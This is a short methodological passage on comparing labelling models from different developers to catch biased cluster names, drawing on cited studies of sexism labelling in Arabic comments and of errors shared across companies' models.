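When two labelling models have different biases, an analyst can notice them by comparing the names the models give a cluster. If the analyst sees only "fraud", nothing suggests that the name reflects one company's way of dividing up harm. With both names, the analyst can ask what each leaves out, and will probably open the cluster to find out. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism in Arabic comments, gives a small example: two families of models had similar overall scores but made opposite kinds of error, with GPT-5.6 Terra calling too many comments sexist. Neither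 the overall scores nor a study of one family alone would have shown this difference.

Comparing models from different developers can also show that an error is not specific to one of them. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* first used only Claude and could not establish whether its mistakes were peculiar to it. Models from three other companies made the same mistakes. In a study of cluster names, a similar result would be a developer effect near zero, and researchers would then look for the cause in the shared text or the prompt.

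The reply works only where the models' biases differ. For example, several companies' models might all label the attacks about toilet breaks "privacy". When the whole industry shares a gap, people who read the attacks are a better second source than any number of similar models.
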